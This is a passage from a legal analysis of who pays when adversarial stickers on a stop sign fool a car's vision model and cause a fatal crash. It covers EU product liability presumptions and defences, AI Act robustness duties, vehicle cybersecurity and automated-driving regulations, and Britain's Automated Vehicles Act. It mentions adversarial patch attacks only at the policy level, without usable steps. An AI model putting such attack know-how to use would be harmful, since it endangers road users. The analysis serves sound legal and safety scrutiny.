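Parliament amended the government's draft so that German courts may also order third parties to disclose evidence. This matters if only the camera's supplier can examine the vision model. A&O Shearman adds that third parties may refuse disclosure to protect their trade secrets, and that if they don't disclose evidence, this creates no presumption against the carmaker.

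Disclosure can't provide test results for the stickers, because the carmaker never tested them. The European Parliament and Council expect a defendant to compile documents from existing information where necessary, but that is different from running a new experiment. The family might have to ask for a court-appointed expert.

Article 10 partly closes the gap through presumptions, which the carmaker can try to disprove. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

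- The carmaker fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The car breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- The damage results from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robotaxi that drives through a visible stop sign at full speed might qualify, but a driver assistance system that misses one probably would not, because drivers know that such systems make mistakes. Under recital 46, the second situation includes a product that lacks a legally required means of recording its operation, so a carmaker cannot benefit from leaving out a required data recorder.

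A more general presumption also covers technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the crash, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the family would not have to explain how the network works. According to Eversheds Sutherland, the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", which may make the presumption easier to use there.

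The family may not need to prove that the stickers' computed pattern fooled the camera. If the recording shows a readable stop sign and the car did not brake, they can argue that the car was defective whether the cause was the pattern, the area the stickers covered or the light. Blaming an adversarial patch may then not help the carmaker's case.

### What the carmaker could have discovered

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test covers both when the product went on sale and the period it remained under the manufacturer's control.

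The company's own ignorance is irrelevant. Recital 52 refers to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", so a carmaker that files a paper unread is in the same position as one that studies it. In Commission v United Kingdom (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser suggested that research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria, might not meet that test. A paper in English on a public website plainly does, and in this case the researchers had also sent it to the company.

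A new, unpublished sticker design is a harder case because the carmaker could argue that it had no way of knowing about that pattern. But the defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, which here is the car's vulnerability, and a company can discover that without finding every pattern. The method for computing such patterns has been public since 2017, and a carmaker with access to its own model can use it to search for weaknesses. The defence might still succeed for an attack that relied on an entirely new principle.

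The defence also does not cover a defect that the company could have found but could not have fixed. A carmaker that says no update stops every adversarial patch has to argue this earlier, when the court decides how much safety the public is entitled to expect. The family does not formally have to propose a reasonable alternative design, as they would in many American states, but a practical fix such as a map check would strengthen their case.

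Member states can remove the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in August 2026, lists nine states whose laws or drafts keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft leaves it out. This difference matters little for a published attack, since the defence would probably fail anyway.

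### Updates after the sale

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A carmaker might argue that its camera was safe by the standards of 2027 and became unsafe only when researchers published the stickers in 2028. This argument is doubtful, because the model had the weakness before anyone found it. Article 11(2) also removes this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

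A car remains under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates (recital 51), but a company that leaves a dangerous weakness unfixed may have to pay for the resulting injuries. A carmaker that learns of a working attack therefore has to choose between paying for a fix and risking liability for crashes.

This could tempt a company to give up control by ending its support early. That would do little to reduce its liability for a sticker attack known before the sale, because the car was already vulnerable when it left the factory, but it might help more with attacks discovered later. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, although many cars stay on the road for longer.

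If the carmaker sends out a fix and the owner does not install it, recital 51 treats the missing update as beyond the manufacturer's control. The motorcyclist's family could then lose that part of their case because of the owner's neglect, but they could still argue that the original software was defective when the car was sold. If the carmaker can install safety updates automatically, it avoids much of this dispute and protects more people.

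### The attacker and the distracted driver

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. This is the clearest difference between European and American law in this case. Recital 55 gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". The article covers any act or omission by a third party, so it can apply even if putting stickers on a sign does not exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability.

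The carmaker can still use the attacker's role to argue that the car was not defective. For example, nobody expects a car to obey a stop sign that someone has removed from an unmapped road. Article 13 applies only after the court has found a defect, so it does not make a carmaker liable for every crime involving its cars.

The driver with the phone is also a third party in relation to the motorcyclist. In the Florida case, Tesla's share of the compensation was limited to its share of the fault. Under Article 13, bystanders could claim full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective car, which would then have to pursue the driver for a contribution. The total in Europe would probably be much lower, because European courts usually award less and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

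If the driver is injured, however, a court may reduce or refuse the driver's compensation because of their own fault.

In many countries, the family would first claim from the car's compulsory insurance. German law, for example, makes a car's keeper liable for injuries on the road even if the keeper was not at fault. The insurer could then sue the carmaker, because Article 5 of the directive lets anyone who has legally taken over a victim's claim seek compensation. Insurers may be more difficult opponents for the carmaker than a bereaved family, because they employ engineers and handle thousands of crashes, and might notice that the same model keeps missing signs with stickers on them.

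### Adversarial examples in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before a product causes any harm. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits adversarial patches.

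Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Article 15(5), which covers attacks by third parties, applies if McAfee's tape was an attack, and Article 15(4) applies if it was just a damaged sign, so the dispute over how to classify the tape matters little here.

Neither paragraph sets a threshold for compliance, and the same certified accuracy could be good for one product and unacceptable for another. The Act leaves methods of measurement to later work by the Commission and others, and the standards that would help companies show compliance are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance, and draws on machine learning research to examine the difficulty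 of applying them.

The Act also defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report has so far. Under Article 3, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, while a company that develops software and sells it under its own name is a provider. A robotaxi company that builds and runs its own system would meet both definitions, and a private motorist would meet neither.

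Article 15 binds providers. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it has to tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Therefore, a hospital that finds that a published attack works on its scanner software could not simply wait for the next release. But the Act does not explicitly require hospitals to look for published attacks.

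These duties apply directly to few of the systems covered so far:

| System | Does Article 15(5) apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Car or robotaxi | No |
| Drone under EU aviation rules | No |
| Airport baggage scanner | No |
| Diagnostic software | Yes, from August 2028, if medical device rules require an outside body to assess it |

The first three come under separate EU laws on vehicles and aviation. For these products, the AI Act instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes new technical rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) amends the two main vehicle regulations to add this requirement. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, these amendments have applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission must now consider adversarial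 examples, but the amendments give carmakers no new duty until it adopts a rule.

Even then, the rule would cover only AI that counts as a safety component. Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. The provider decides what the system is intended to do. A camera that only displays the speed limit could fall outside the definition, while one intended to prevent crashes at junctions should fall within it. A company might describe a borderline feature as a convenience to avoid the rule, but it would then have to be careful about advertising the feature as a safety benefit.

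The same amendment delayed the high-risk duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes medical devices in the second group.

### Cybersecurity rules for vehicles

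Cars have their own cybersecurity rules under UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. To get a model approved, a manufacturer must assess the model's cyber risks, protect the car against them and show that it can monitor new threats throughout the car's life. It must also deal with serious vulnerabilities within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

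The regulation's long list of possible threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. A sticker on a road sign is quite similar, since it also gives a working sensor misleading input without breaking into any software. But the magnet example appears under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A carmaker could argue that a sticker on a sign touches no component. The list does not mention altered road signs, although the American regulator's voluntary guidance does.

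The better reading is that a manufacturer should at least assess the attack, because the regulation requires it to consider new threats as they appear and the list is not meant to be complete. If a court agreed, ignoring the paper about the stickers could also count against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead to a presumption that the car is defective. The family would have to show that the rule was intended to prevent this kind of crash and that the car itself failed to comply, since a gap in the company's procedures might not be enough.

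### Rules for automated driving

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on driverless cars requires a manufacturer to show that its system can handle foreseeable traffic situations, including critical ones, within its stated conditions, and to report safety problems once the vehicles are in use. The regulation does not include a test with adversarial patches, but a damaged or partly covered stop sign is a foreseeable situation, so a manufacturer would find it hard to leave altered signs out of its safety argument entirely.

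UN Regulation 157 covers a narrower kind of automation, in which the car keeps its lane on suitable roads and a person must be ready to take over. It requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, and manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155. The uncertainty about stickers under Regulation 155 therefore also applies to Regulation 157.

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a much broader regulation on automated driving. It relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in service. As with UL 4600, the safety case can cover a new attack without a change in the rules, but the result depends on how much the auditor knows about adversarial patches.

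### Britain's answerable entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses who is responsible for how a car drives, a question the Product Liability Directive leaves to the courts. Each authorised model must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. This entity must ensure that the car continues to meet the conditions of its authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. When nobody is in the driving seat, a separate licensed operator oversees the journey.

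The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car's failure to stop counts against it under this standard, even if the stickers were a deliberate attack. But the comparison concerns the general level of safety, so a model would not necessarily lose its authorisation for missing one sign. A car that crashes far less often than people do could meet the standard despite having a weakness that human drivers don't have.

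The authorities can fine the entity, order it to correct a problem or suspend the authorisation, even if no one has been injured. It is also a crime to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information that the Act requires. If a company's own tests showed that stickers of a published design kept its cars from detecting stop signs, it would take a serious risk by omitting those results from its answers to the regulator.

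The Act is not yet fully in force. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

Under an Act of 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove a defect. If the evidence about the stickers is unclear, the insurer takes on that dispute, which leaves the victim considerably better off than under the EU directive.

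British product liability law still follows the 1985 directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow in late 2027. Northern Ireland has to apply the new EU directive under its special trade arrangements, so a British carmaker could face different rules there than in the rest of the UK.

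### Should carmakers insure people against vandals?

Under strict liability, a company pays for damage from a defect even if it was careful. The main objection in a patch case is that this makes a carmaker insure strangers against vandalism. The company did not put up the stickers, cannot prevent anyone from doing so and has no record of past attacks from which to calculate a premium. It will raise its prices, so careful drivers will pay for other people's crimes.

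At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce made a related complaint, warning that the bill could make products more expensive and endanger Germany as a place to do business, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Kulaga criticized the bill's scope, which the chamber thought went further than the EU required, and its weak protection of trade secrets. Kulaga did not attack strict liability itself, which German product law has had since 1989. The final act added an expert review to protect trade secrets.

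Supporters reply that only the manufacturer can change the product. The German government made this point when it introduced the bill, arguing that manufacturers who keep control through updates can still prevent defects after the product has left the factory (Bundestag, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). A carmaker can retrain its model, add a map check or switch off a dangerous function in every car at once. The motorcyclist can do none of this and does not know which cars have the weakness.

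The reply is convincing where a simple update would work. It is less convincing for a pattern that no known update can stop, because a manufacturer that can change the software may still be unable to fix it. The manufacturer can still restrict where the system runs, but at some point the loss of a useful safety feature could cause more deaths than the attacks. A fair court would take this into account when it decides what the public is entitled to expect. Strict liability for a design would therefore still involve part of the American argument about reasonable precautions.

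The company also has to cover less than the insurance objection implies. It pays an injured person only if its product was less safe than it should have been, and a protester who puts a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet or burns the car has not necessarily exposed a defect.

Spreading the cost need not be expensive either. If patch crashes caused $15 million in losses over ten years in a fleet of a million cars, compensation would come to $15 per car over the whole period. A buyer would hardly notice that amount, but a single family could not bear the losses from its own crash. The cost per customer could be much higher for a small drone maker with a thousand customers. It could also be much higher for a large carmaker if someone published a sticker design that worked on the entire fleet, because many crashes might happen before an update was ready. Insurers dislike risks like this, where one cause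 can produce many claims at once.

Strict liability has another advantage, whatever the size of the premium. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may have to estimate the likelihood of an attack without data. Under the directive, a carmaker whose car is defective pays for the harm if its own estimate was wrong. It also gains nothing from avoiding the evidence, because the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so the company that filed the paper unread would have done better to spend a few days testing on a track.
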